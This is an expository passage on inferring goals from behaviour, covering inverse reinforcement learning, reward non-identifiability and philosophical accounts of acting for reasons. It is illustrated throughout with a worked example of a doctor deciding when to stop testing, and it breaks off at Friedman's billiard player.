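Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts of people are considerably more complex than the odd ones, so that choosing the simplest explanation would mean choosing a wrong one. To prove this, they would need to define "sensible", which they think would probably solve the whole problem. Their main argument is that an account of a person's goals and biases has to include many details that the policy doesn't settle. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include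 how strong this bias is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and between people, and can change when a person hears a good argument.

This is plausible for people but doesn't fit the invented doctor, who plans perfectly. A sensible account of her needs only two costs, the error rates, Bayes' rule and a search for the best policy. That account might be about as simple as the odd ones, but we still couldn't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to be right or wrong.

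Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the rote doctor about as simple as before. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude her either, because her reward is zero. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three odd pairs, but it could still allow a doctor who follows the list by rote when the first result is negative and for pleasure when it is positive.

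Opposite goals can both plausibly explain the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. For this hand, her reward under one explanation is exactly the negative of her reward under the other.

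If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, though we would have to be sure that a variable called "cards" actually represented the cards. If she were human, we would look at what she does in other situations, such as when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already make many assumptions when we interpret those situations.

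They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which goals people are likely to have. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share such assumptions, and the theorem implies that they can't have got them from behaviour alone. An auditor would reject the idea that the doctor is trying to misdiagnose her patients and failing. The auditor would almost certainly be right, but she would be relying on these assumptions rather than on anything in the files.

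The two authors were mainly thinking of machines that learn what people want in order to help them get it. A machine that settled on the reversed reward would try to increase misdiagnoses.

### Rewards that no choice can tell apart

Suppose that the analyst does assume good planning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward still leave the behaviour exactly as it was. The best known is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

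R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ gives each state a number, which is zero for a closed case. γ, the weight on rewards one step later, is 1 for the doctor. She might, for example, enjoy it when the evidence leans one way, gaining 5 units when the results become uneven and losing 5 when they draw level again or when she closes a case with uneven results. Each case starts level, so every gain is followed by an equal loss by the time the case closes. The extra terms add up to zero whatever she does, so the best policy stays the same and nobody could tell from her files whether she feels this enjoyment.

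Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. A planner considers only the average reward, so its choices stay the same if the average does. Half of her patients are sick, so the first test is equally likely to be positive or negative. A reward of −1 for either result is therefore equivalent to −200 for a negative result and +198 for a positive one.

If she moves to a clinic where 60% of patients are healthy, a first test comes back negative 52% of the time. Under the strange reward, that test now loses an average of 9 units, so a planner using it would announce "healthy" without testing. The real doctor would test, because she already does so when she thinks a patient is 60% likely to be healthy. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, we can pick any average reward for an action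 and find a reward function that produces it while still fitting the old behaviour perfectly. This particular freedom disappears if the reward can depend only on the present state and the action, and not on the outcome.

People often infer rewards to make predictions about new situations. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how economists did this for Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the world's highest, and it has varied so little that researchers couldn't learn from past records what a lower rate would do. They therefore estimated what car buyers want and used those estimates to calculate how buyers would respond to a lower rate. Such a calculation needs the right preferences, or at least ones that predict the same response to the new tax.

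More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A hospital that wants a program to take over the same clinic can use any reward that fits the doctor's choices. An auditor who wants to know what the doctor was trying to achieve needs the reward itself, so almost any ambiguity is a problem.

An imperfect doctor can reveal more about her reward than a perfect one. A perfect planner shows only which action is best, which is why the analyst could narrow the cost of a misdiagnosis only to between 31 and 54 tests. Suppose instead that the doctor's choices follow

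P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(a′)/σ)

where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now, and σ sets how random she is. If she announces nine times in ten after two negatives, the analyst can calculate how much better announcing is than testing, in units of σ. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who knows the amount of randomness can then recover the reward except for potential shaping and movements between outcomes. This works only if her lapses really follow the formula.

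Rawat and Rust point out that economists and machine-learning researchers derived the formula in different ways. In the economists' version, the doctor always does what is best for her, but she sees things that the analyst doesn't, such as a full waiting room, and these vary from case to case. In the machine-learning version, an added term called entropy rewards her for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, and mention a third derivation, in which it represents the effort of finding out which option is better. So a doctor who announces nine times in ten may be responding to the waiting room, mixing her actions on purpose, or saving herself the effort of working out the best one.

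Recent mathematical work confirms and extends these limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same policy, they also lead to the same distribution of files, so no method that uses only the files can separate them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping remains possible when states and actions are continuous, as the doctor's beliefs are. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines a separate set of compatible rewards for each assumption about how the agent chooses, so an analyst who changes his mind about the doctor's lapses has to work out a new set.

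Adding a rule, such as that a certain action always has a reward of zero, can force a unique answer. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance is the best policy for some reward with an entropy term. If the doctor who goes by two results in a row occasionally slipped, she would also get a well-defined reward, which need not be anything she cares about. Finding a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that the agent pursues it.

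*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an agent's picture of the world, including what it thinks causes what. The paper examines which actions an agent might take in changed conditions, given that any picture that fits its behaviour could be the one it holds, without trying to list all those pictures. An analyst could reason this way about the informed and trusting doctors. He can be confident that either would announce "healthy" after two negatives, and he can report that he doesn't know what the doctor would do after + − + − + − −.

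### Fixing some assumptions openly

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett and colleagues accept that inferring anything useful from behaviour requires some assumptions about the agent, but they think most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes too much. It treats the agent as a perfect planner and uses the reward alone to explain her behaviour. An analyst can't easily tell from a reward whether a clinician is inflexible or overconfident.

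One proposed compromise is for the analyst to choose a family of planners and divide its parameters into two groups. He sets the "normative" parameters himself and estimates the "descriptive" ones from the files. He then runs the planner with both, which gives the behaviour in the family that best matches the agent's. If the family doesn't include the doctor who goes by two results in a row, the analyst gets the nearest doctor it does include.

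For instance, a hospital might decide for itself that a misdiagnosis is as bad as 40 tests. It would then ask how consistently the doctor pursues the hospital's goal, instead of what she wants, and whether she seems optimistic or pessimistic about the world. Jarrett and colleagues built a model with three such descriptive parameters. Flexibility is how readily she departs from a baseline, such as clinical guidelines, when she expects a better result from something else. Optimism is how far her view of the world leans towards things turning out well. Adaptivity is how willing she is to change her beliefs when a result surprises her.

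Jarrett and colleagues insist that the fixed values are "active specifications", not assumptions about what goes on in a clinician's head. Their method therefore interprets the clinician's behaviour against a standard that the analyst has declared. This answers part of the objection from Armstrong and Mindermann, who had themselves concluded that inference needs normative assumptions. Once the hospital has fixed the goal and ruled out perverse planners, the doctor who longs to be wrong is no longer a possible explanation of the choices. The files may still leave some of the descriptive parameters undetermined. For these, Jarrett and colleagues suggest Bayesian inference, which again requires the analyst to choose a prior.

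What the analyst finds also depends on which quantity he holds fixed. Suppose he has the short files of a doctor who announces "healthy" after two negatives and of a colleague who waits for three. He assumes that both start at 50%. If he fixes the test's error rates at their real values, he infers that the doctor wants to be 69% sure and her colleague 77%, so the colleague is more cautious. If he instead assumes that both want to be 90% sure, he infers that the doctor believes the test misses 20% of the sick and her colleague believes it misses 29%. In that case, the two are equally cautious, and the colleague is better informed about the test.

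Each reading is correct by its own standard, and an analyst who states which standard he used misleads nobody. But the two readings imply different responses for a hospital that thinks the doctor stops testing too early. If she knows the test's error rates and is content to be 69% sure, a lecture on them will change nothing. If she wants to be 90% sure but has the miss rate wrong, the same lecture should make her wait until negative results outnumber positives by six.

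## Direct and indirect explanations

A hospital that teaches a doctor about her test's error rates is relying on her wish to be right. Both readings of her files give the level of confidence at which she stops testing, but neither includes that wish or explains why she wants that much confidence and no more.

An account of this kind is direct, in Hüyük and colleagues' sense, because it states the rule for her actions. An indirect account states a goal, usually as a reward, and the analyst has to compute the actions from it. To apply a direct account, he needs only what the doctor has seen so far. To apply an indirect one, he also needs to know what each action might lead to, and he has to compare the possible futures, including those with tests she may never run. A confidence rule takes some arithmetic too, to turn test results into a percentage, but that arithmetic uses only tests she has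 already run.

A direct explanation can be longer and harder to understand than an indirect one. A table of 6,000 histories is direct and very long, whereas "a mistake is as bad as 50 tests" is indirect and very short. The weights of a cloning network are also direct, because they give the doctor's next action without any planning, but no auditor could make sense of them. Anybody can understand the comparison between a mistake and 50 tests.

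Whether an explanation is direct does not depend on how long before the action a cause occurred. "She orders an extra test for anyone whose mother had the disease" is direct because it is a rule for actions, even though the mother may have fallen ill decades ago. An explanation that cites the consequences of a mistake is still indirect, even if the doctor thinks about them a second before she speaks.

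### Four accounts of one doctor

Here are four accounts of the doctor who waits for a lead of two. All of them fit every choice in her files.

| Account | Direct or indirect | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| A table of every history and the action that followed it | Direct | Little |
| She announces a diagnosis once she is 65% sure of it | Direct | More |
| A mistake costs as much as 50 tests, and she plans accordingly | Indirect | Possibly a great deal |
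| She gets a reward for doing whatever she in fact does | Indirect | Nothing |

The table only repeats what she did. The 65% threshold connects all the histories through her confidence, so it also explains why opposite results cancel out, but not why 65% is enough. The penalty for a mistake could explain that, if it is part of why she stops. The reward for doing whatever she does is one of the empty rewards that would fit any behaviour. It has the form of a goal, but the analyst has to know her actions before he can write it down.

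An analyst who has settled whether an account is direct therefore still has to ask how much it explains.

### From a price to an action

Suppose a doctor faces a penalty of 100 units for a wrong diagnosis of either kind and 2 units for each test. After one negative result, she is 60% sure that the patient is healthy. These penalties don't determine whether she tests again until we also specify how she plans.

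Of 100 patients in this position, 60 are healthy and 40 are sick. If she announces "healthy" for all of them, she makes 40 mistakes. If she gives everyone one more test, 52 get a second negative (36 healthy and 16 sick) and 48 get a positive (24 healthy and 24 sick). She announces "healthy" for the 52 and is wrong about 16. The other 48 are as likely to be sick as healthy, so she will be wrong about 24 of them whatever she announces. She still makes 40 mistakes in total, after using 100 more tests.

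But she can test the 48 once more before diagnosing them. If she goes by the result, she is wrong about 40% of them, or 19.2 people on average. Together with the 16, that makes 35.2 mistakes instead of 40.

| Plan after one negative | Chance of a mistake | Average number of further tests | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce now | 40% | 0 | 40.0 |
| One more test, then announce | 40% | 1 | 42.0 |
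| One more test, and another if it is positive | 35.2% | 1.48 | 38.2 |

A doctor who looks only one test ahead announces "healthy", because that costs 40 and testing once more first would cost 42. A doctor who looks two tests ahead finds the plan that costs 38.2, so she tests again. If the second result is also negative, she is 69% sure that the patient is healthy. Even two positives in a row would then only bring her back to 50%, which gives her no reason to prefer "sick". Neither one nor two more tests can reduce her chance of a mistake, so she stops.

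These two doctors have the same costs, beliefs and test. They behave differently because one looks further ahead, and no change in the costs would make up for the other's short-sightedness. However bad a misdiagnosis is, the short-sighted doctor will never wait for a second negative result, because as far as she can see, another test never prevents a mistake.

The same calculation weakens an earlier estimate. An analyst who assumes perfect planning concludes that the doctor considers one misdiagnosis as bad as between about 31 and 54 tests. If the doctor looks only two tests ahead, the lower limit stays the same but there is no upper limit. She would stop after two negatives even if she considered a misdiagnosis as bad as a thousand tests, because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see how more tests could help.

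### INTERPOLE's case for the direct account

Hüyük and colleagues left rewards out of INTERPOLE partly because they wanted to explain individual decisions. A reward describes the whole task, so in their view it doesn't help explain why a doctor ordered a particular scan.

Clinical guidelines often leave the decisive step to the doctor's judgement, and a direct account can help show how doctors make it. A guideline might tell doctors to test every new patient for a disease, and to test for its sub-type if there is a "significant" risk that the patient has it. INTERPOLE can estimate what risk doctors treat as significant, because the boundary between ordering the second test and declaring the patient healthy lies halfway between two mean vectors. For example, if these vectors corresponded to disease risks of 50% and 10%, doctors would treat any risk above 30% as significant. An analyst who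 estimated a reward instead would need to plan first to find this threshold.

The other part of their case concerns computing. INTERPOLE fits its parameters by small adjustments, so at each step it must calculate how a slight change in each would affect the probability of the recorded actions. Suppose it raises the miss rate the doctor assumes from 40% to 41%. Her estimated belief after two negatives falls from 69.2% to 68.2%. With mean vectors, the formula for π(a | b) then gives the effect on her actions directly. According to Proposition 2 in the paper, this always works. The program treats each step of a case like a layer of a neural network and passes the derivatives back through the layers, a standard technique called backpropagation through time. The computation grows in proportion to the number of files and no faster than the square of their length.

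With a reward, the probability of an action would follow the exponential formula for imperfect choices from the previous section, with σ set at 1. It would depend on q(b, a), the total reward she can expect if she takes action a while holding belief b and plans well afterwards. The derivative for a parameter θ is then

∂ log π(a | b) / ∂θ = ∂q(b, a)/∂θ − Σₐ′ π(a′ | b) × ∂q(b, a′)/∂θ

The derivative ∂q/∂θ is hard to compute because a doctor who thinks the test misses 41% of sick patients will also expect less from her future tests. The change in q at one belief therefore depends on the change in q at every belief she might hold later. Hüyük and colleagues show that this leads to an equation of the same kind as the planning problem, so computing a single derivative is at least as hard as planning under uncertainty in general. They call this intractable in Proposition 1. Ordinary planning programs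 save work by relying on the rewards being a convex function of the belief, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. The corresponding quantity here isn't always convex. In their counterexample, it is zero at beliefs of 50% and 100% but positive at 75%.

This is a good reason to prefer mean vectors when fitting a large model, but it is irrelevant to whether a doctor has a goal. The difficulty also depends on the size of the problem. The clinic's planning problem fits in a small table, and two of the rival methods estimated rewards by trying random changes and running a planner. If a doctor weighs costs, a model without them is easier to fit but omits something true about her.

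The experiments also do not show that direct rules copy behaviour better. In the clinic with well-informed doctors, the rival method that fitted mean vectors had a somewhat lower policy mismatch than the one that fitted a reward to the same estimated environment, but the results varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Nine clinicians

The nine clinicians who preferred a path of beliefs to a record of actions and observations also compared a direct explanation with an indirect one. Hüyük and colleagues had first given them a short presentation on the Alzheimer's data, rewards and beliefs, without mentioning INTERPOLE. Each clinician then saw two policies that different methods had learned from those data, one stated as a reward function and the other as decision boundaries, and chose the one that more readily expressed a given hypothesis. Seven chose the decision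 boundaries and two chose the reward function.

Seven out of nine is weak evidence. If each clinician had chosen by tossing a coin, there would be a 9% chance that at least seven picked the boundaries.

The clinicians' comments raise further doubts. One always prefers pictures to tables, and another thinks any diagram is better than none, so some may have chosen the diagram of the boundaries simply because it is a picture. A third picked the boundaries but thought that doctors were more familiar with the other option. A fourth wrote that the boundaries best conveyed how likely the doctor was to order an MRI, but not how informative the scan would be.

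That last comment suggests that the hypothesis was about how likely a scan was, which is what a direct account gives. If the clinicians had been asked what the scan was for, more of them might have chosen the reward.

### What a goal adds

The usual argument for rewards is that they carry over to new situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this argument in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wrote that reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that a reward defines a task more briefly and robustly than a policy does, and transfers better.

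The doctor's case shows how this works. Three accounts of her agree about everything she does in her own clinic. They are the rule that she waits for a lead of two, the 65% threshold, and perfect planning with a mistake that costs as much as 50 tests. Now suppose she moves to another clinic and gets one negative result. This is what each account predicts:

| Clinic | Lead of two | 65% threshold | Costs and planning |
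|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | Tests again | Tests again | Tests again |
| A better test, wrong for 10% of patients | Tests again | Announces "healthy" | Tests again |
| The old test at twice the price | Tests again | Tests again | Announces "healthy" |
| The old test, with 60% of patients healthy | Tests again | Announces "healthy" | Announces "healthy" |

A planner with the better test is already 90% sure after one negative result, but a second test would still prevent enough mistakes to be worth running. She runs it, and after another negative she is almost 99% sure. The 65% was roughly the point where the old test stopped being worth running, not a target, and that point changes with the test. These predictions would be the same whether a mistake was as bad as running 31 tests or 54, so the analyst doesn't need to know the exact figure.

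He does need to know how she plans. If she looks only two tests ahead and a mistake costs as much as 100 tests, doubling the price of the test will not stop her from testing again. He also needs the right kind of reward, because Skalse and colleagues showed that some rewards fit the old behaviour perfectly but lead to absurd choices in other situations.

A reward carries over better to new settings only if the agent adapts her actions to her goal. A doctor drilled in training to stop at 65% will stop at 65% in every clinic, so we would predict her decisions correctly from that threshold but not from a reward.

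We can also use goals to answer a kind of question that rules leave open. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cook who puts a pot on the hob. Asked why, the cook would probably say that they want pasta, not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, although a model of the cook's behaviour might well rely on those facts. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions.

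### Bennett's thermostat

However, people attribute goals to almost anything. They might say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing its switch will warm it, and so closes the switch. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Bennett uses this example to ask when such talk is legitimate. We can say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. The second description covers everything the thermostat does without mentioning a goal. Bennett thinks that in such a case we should reject the explanation in terms of a goal as false, even if it is stimulating to think about.

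His general test, the "unity condition", is that a goal must unite a range of behaviour that no single mechanism covers. A hungry animal runs, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still, and it responds to many different sights, sounds and smells. In every case, it has evidence that some movement will get it food, and it makes that movement. A chemical explanation of each episode may go deeper, but it won't show this shared pattern. The goal also allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible, such as that the animal will pursue a particular rabbit by some means.

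A chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly looks as if it wants the fly. Suppose we found that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and takes this response as evidence for his condition.

Christopher Peacocke objected that on this view a creature with only one way of catching flies couldn't be acting intentionally. Bennett answers that if one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuition that thought guides it. But the creature does meet his condition if many different clues produce the movement. Others have worried that we know too little about animals' nervous systems to rule out a single mechanism. Bennett replies that the variety of what animals do is good enough evidence against one. He also thinks legitimacy is a matter of degree, so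 explaining behaviour by a goal is more legitimate when the goal replaces thousands of mechanisms than when it replaces a handful.

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, gives the example of an animal that seems to avoid leopards. It may only be making a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell. To find out, observers have to see what it does when something other than the smell indicates a leopard, or when that movement would not get it away. If it still escapes, perhaps after a few trials from which it can learn, the goal of avoiding leopards explains something that the reflex cannot.

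The doctor does badly by this standard as long as she stays in her own clinic. Everything she does there follows one rule about how many positives and negatives she has seen, so saying that she wants to avoid mistakes would explain no more than saying that the thermostat wants warmth. The goal would help explain her behaviour if she also stopped sooner when tests became expensive, rang a colleague who knew the family, and sent a patient for a scan when the results kept disagreeing. No rule about counting results covers all of that, but "she does what she thinks will avoid a mistake without spending too much" does. An analyst with files from only one clinic can't tell whether she would act in these ways.

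INTERPOLE's account is harder to classify. Its beliefs group test results by what they are evidence of, which is more than a reflex does. But Bennett takes it as uncontroversial that a belief leads to behaviour only in combination with a desire, and INTERPOLE contains no desires, so the decision boundary has to take their place. If a lawsuit made the doctor dread misdiagnosis, she would read each result as before but demand more confidence before deciding. INTERPOLE could detect that the boundary had moved but could not explain why.

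### The outcome an agent was heading for

When the agent is a program, researchers can look for its goals in what it learned. Many programs learn by estimating the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total reward that should follow it. Yau and colleagues asked whether one could work out from these values, after training, which outcome had given an action a high value.

When several policies are equally good, a counterexample proves that it is not always possible to tell from a program's values which route it plans to take. In the example, a starting point has two exits, each leading to a place where the right move earns 2 points and the wrong one earns 1. Both exits have a value of 2, so the intended route can't be worked out from that number.

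The doctor's plan after one negative result has the same problem. Its expected cost of 38.2 comes from a 35.2% chance of a mistake and an average of 1.48 more tests. A doctor who expected to run 19 more tests and make no mistakes would have almost the same expected cost.

The proof is narrower than it may sound. If one action is clearly best at every step, anyone who knows the rules of the game can use the program's values to work out its actions to the end. But this shows what the program will do now, while its values reflect what happened during training, and the two can differ.

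Yau and colleagues therefore keep a second record during training, which they call a belief map. (It has nothing to do with belief in the sense of probabilities over hidden states.) For each situation s and action a, the map H(s, a) lists how often the program expects to visit every later situation and take every later action. Whenever the program revises a value, it revises the map in the same way:

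H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1ₛ,ₐ + γ × H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here 1ₛ,ₐ marks the present situation and action, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the best action there, α is the learning rate, and γ is the weight on later steps. If the map and the values both start at zero, multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the learned value. The doctor's map would list 0.352 mistakes and 1.48 tests, so the sum is 0.352 × 100 + 1.48 × 2 ≈ 38.2.

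One program learned a simplified game of blackjack from a small, fixed set of games and stopped taking cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Simulating its future games would not have revealed this, because the mistake was in what it expected. In a taxi game, comparing the maps for the two best actions showed that the program had found two equally good routes.

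Yau and colleagues call these outcomes "intended", but the maps contain everything the program expects, including outcomes that count against an action. The doctor, for example, expects to be wrong about 35% of such patients but doesn't intend to be. The method works best on small problems, and the guarantee no longer holds when a neural network estimates the values. The method also can't be used on a human doctor, because nobody recorded a map while she was learning her job.

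### Purposes read from a record of behaviour

Another method needs only a record of what the agent did. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) build a policy graph by sorting the agent's situations into a limited number of types, then counting how often each action followed each type and what happened next. A person then proposes a purpose, called a desire and defined as performing a certain action in a certain type of situation. The agent's "intention" in any situation is the probability, according to the graph, that it will go on to fulfil the desire.

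A policy graph is a direct account, so the method runs in the opposite direction from planning. It starts with the actions and works out which of the proposed purposes they tend to fulfil. It attributes a purpose only where the agent's probability of fulfilling it meets a threshold that the user sets, such as 50%. With a lower threshold, more of the behaviour gets an explanation, but more of the explanations are wrong.

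They tested this on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two agents make onion soup. They observed each pair of agents for 1,500 rounds and proposed three purposes: starting a pot, adding to one, and serving soup. In a small kitchen, one agent mostly cooked and the other mostly served. In a divided kitchen, an agent that had to wait for its partner to pass it onions spent 80% of its time with no purpose the method could detect.

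In one example, an agent is holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup. The method attributes to it an intention to serve, with a probability of 50.5%, and explains its using the dish on the pot by the fact that this makes serving 8 percentage points more likely. The probability of 50.5% is low because the other agent may be fetching a dish too, in which case this one often gives up. If the threshold had been 51% instead of 50%, the method would have attributed no intention to the agent.

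A more serious problem is that the method measures what an agent is likely to bring about, which may not be what the agent is acting for. After one negative result, for example, the doctor has a 76% chance of eventually announcing "healthy". If the analyst proposed "to announce 'healthy'" as a purpose, the method would attribute it to her, but she is testing again because she hasn't made up her mind. "To close the case" would score 100% in every situation, since she always closes it in the end.

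The answers to "why" have a related weakness. The method cites a purpose when the action raises the chance of fulfilling it, either on average or with some luck. For an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, the average rise is zero, because the current probability already assumes that action. The doctor's second test has a 52% chance of raising the probability of "announce 'healthy'" from 76% to 100%, and a 48% chance of lowering it to 50%. The average is still 76%, so the method could cite this purpose only by pointing to the lucky case.

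Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, works on the same method and identifies part of the problem. The score combines how much the agent wants an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. Montese proposes comparing the score with a "potential intention", the highest score the agent could get if it chose every action with that outcome in mind. A large gap would suggest that the agent isn't pursuing the outcome. Montese also wants to allow for agents with several purposes at once. A self-driving car that brakes when another vehicle cuts in may have been trying both to change lanes and to avoid a collision, with safety taking priority. The doctor likewise has to balance avoiding mistakes against ordering fewer tests.

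The comparison fails for the doctor if the analyst builds the graph from her files alone. If her purpose were to announce "healthy", she could do so straight after the first negative, which would give a potential score of 100% against her actual 76%. But she never does this, so the graph's only action for that situation is another test, and the potential score is also 76%. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, policy graphs can't explain anything in terms of actions that the agent never took.

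## Reasons, goals and as-if descriptions

After one negative result, the doctor will probably announce "healthy", but that is not why she runs another test. An outcome can fit everything she does without being her purpose. An analyst can also make a less obvious mistake by attributing to her a belief and a goal that she has but that didn't cause her to act.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson described this possibility in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his view, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together her "primary reason". The attitude can be a lifelong principle or a passing whim. For example, the doctor might want to close cases without wasting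 tests and believe that announcing now would do that.

A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to turn on a light and also alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one action, but wanting the light on explains only flipping the switch, not alerting the prowler. When the doctor announces "healthy", she also frees a room for the next patient and sometimes sends a sick person home. The files record the announcement but not which of these things she meant to do.

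Davidson's main point is that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose the head of the clinic has told everyone to close a case as soon as one kind of result leads by two. The doctor knows the test's error rates. After two negatives she is 69% sure the patient is healthy, and she thinks 65% is enough. But she announces "healthy" because she always does as she is told. An analyst could estimate her beliefs and threshold exactly, with a belief mismatch of zero, and still give the wrong explanation.

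A model that makes a doctor's choices look reasonable hasn't yet explained them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to justify it and which guide her. The fact that another test would cost more than it saved is a normative reason for the doctor to stop testing, but it is a motivating reason only if it guided her.

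According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Some of them thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn. He knows that he ought to signal and that this is how to do it, so we understand the movement as a signal. Davidson replies that this shows the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend. The reason explains the action only if he raised his arm because of it, and Davidson takes this to be the ordinary "because" of cause and effect.

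Davidson's opponents also argued that causes involve general laws, which we learn from many observations, but we usually know why somebody acted without knowing any such law. Davidson accepts that explanations by reasons don't depend on stating laws, but he thinks they can still be causal. Speaks (2004) notes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's main argument for this is the lack of a real alternative. So anyone who could give a non-causal account of the "because" in "she acted because of that reason" could answer him.

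Even when a belief and a wish cause a movement, the movement may not be intentional. Speaks quotes a later example of Davidson's, in which a climber holds another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and his belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Similarly, the thought of closing a long case might so fluster the doctor that she blurts out "healthy". Davidson's account therefore requires the belief and the wish to cause the action "in the right way", which is difficult to spell out. INTERPOLE's formula for action gives the probability of an announcement at each level of belief, and that probability could be the same whether the doctor decides to make the announcement or blurts it out.

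### Thinking it through again

Some philosophers hold that we explain an action by showing how it made sense to the agent, given her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the causal view remains dominant, but this alternative has a long history, especially among people who think about how historians work.

The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood gave the best-known version in *The Idea of History* (1946). To explain why Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a historian has to work out how Caesar saw his situation and then rethink the problem as he did. Once she sees why crossing was the thing to do, she has explained it without needing a general law about ambitious generals. Collingwood called this re-enactment. Jane Heal made a related proposal about everyday life in "Replication and Functionalism" (1986). We can work out what a colleague will conclude from some evidence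 by starting from the colleague's beliefs and thinking about the evidence ourselves. We don't need a theory of how minds work to do this.

An auditor could do this with the doctor. Given two negative results, she asks what another test could change. Even a positive result would leave her 60% sure that the patient was healthy, so she would announce "healthy" either way. She can therefore see why someone might stop testing at this point.

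Copying the doctor's choices involves none of this. A clone can go from two negatives to "healthy" without any step that corresponds to considering what another test would change. A receptionist could do the same by following the four-line list, without thinking about the diagnosis. An auditor who made an arithmetic mistake might choose differently from the doctor and still understand her better than the receptionist does. The nine clinicians who preferred a path of beliefs to a bare record may have done so partly because they could work through the reasoning themselves.

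Hempel's objection to methods of this kind was that imagining oneself in somebody's place can suggest an explanation but can't show that it is true. For example, the auditor's reasoning about the next test is sound and would make sense to the obedient doctor, but the doctor never went through it. Collingwood would answer that the historian has to rethink the thought the agent actually had, and establish from evidence what it was. The clinic's files contain very little such evidence.

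### Habits that happen to be sensible

Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given any flowers. Either fact would justify buying them. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, asks what would make one of these facts rather than the other Ashwin's reason.

"Mentalists" (Butterfill counts Davidson as one) say that Ashwin's reason for buying lilies depends on his state of mind, such as which belief he acted on. "Teleologists" say that it depends on what the action is for, which we can find out without knowing what Ashwin thinks. On one version, people keep buying lilies because it has worked in the past, and it worked because the recipients liked lilies. Ashwin's reason is then that Sarah likes them.

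Butterfill argues that the two views describe different kinds of action. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running with no thought except dismay at missing it. She may not be thinking about reaching the bus before it leaves, or about getting the driver to see her and wait, but her run still has a purpose and there are good reasons for it. On other occasions, people act partly because they are aware of a reason and find it a good one.

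The difference matters for fitted goals because a habit can be well suited to a goal that nobody has. Suppose that the doctors at one hospital wait for a lead of one, two or three, depending on who trained them. If a mistake costs as much as 40 tests, waiting for a lead of two is the cheapest of these habits. If the hospital assigns its trainees each year to the doctors who had the lowest costs, nearly everyone will eventually wait for a lead of two. An analyst who assumes perfect planning will then infer that these doctors weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of a test, though none of them need ever have compared the two. The costs do explain why the habit spread, and for a Teleologist they may also give a doctor her reason for stopping, though not for a Mentalist.

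### The billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman thought this distinction was irrelevant for many purposes. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a collection of papers about his 1953 essay of the same name, describes the essay as the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman was answering critics who said economic theory is unrealistic because businessmen don't calculate the way it assumes.

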